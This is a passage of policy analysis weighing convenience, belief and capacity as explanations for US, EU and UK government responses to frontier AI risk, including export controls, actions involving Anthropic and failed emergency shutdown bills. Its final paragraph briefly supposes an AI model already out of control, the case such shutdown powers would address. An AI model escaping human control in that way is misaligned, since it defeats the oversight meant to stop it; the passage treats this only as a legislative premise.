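Convenience and belief are very hard to separate as explanations for the chip controls. A ban on the whole country suggests that officials also wanted a relative gain, but on Kot's explanation they could have sincerely favored the same policy. Capacity helps explain why they chose chips, because an existing agency could control them.

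Convenience explains the H200 sales, but it was mainly commercial. Nvidia wanted the revenue and Trump wanted a share of it. Anyone who defines convenience only as what serves the rivalry with China will misunderstand this decision.

The June order provides evidence for both explanations. Officials took up the subject because of what they had learned about Mythos, which supports belief, but they then weakened the remedy to protect American competitiveness, which supports convenience.

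The letter to Anthropic is the best evidence against convenience as the explanation, because it hurt a leading American company during a race the government said it had to win. Capacity explains why Lutnick used export law. The government may also have had a motive unrelated to the three explanations, its quarrel with Anthropic.

European officials seem to have believed in the risk, and they built an office to deal with it rather than just using the powers they already had. The fact that American companies would bear most of the cost helped. In Britain, the researchers at UK AISI responded to what they had seen. Ministers separately chose not to legislate, and dependence on American goodwill explains that choice better than doubt about the institute's findings.

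The September refusal fits the convenience explanation best. The evidence had become much stronger since the spring, and Trump gave the lead over China as his reason. His disbelief was probably real to some extent, though it did not seem to change with events. He lacked clear legal power to slow companies down, but he did not ask Congress for it.

The failure of Warner's bill is too ambiguous to rate, because a single senator stopped it and gave several reasons. The emergency shutdown bills are harder to explain by convenience. The government would use the shutdown power only when a model was already out of control, so the power would barely reduce America's lead, and a government competing with China should have welcomed it. Yet Senator Kennedy tried to pass such a bill in September and also failed. Slow procedure and a general dislike of regulation explain his failure better than the rivalry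 with China does.
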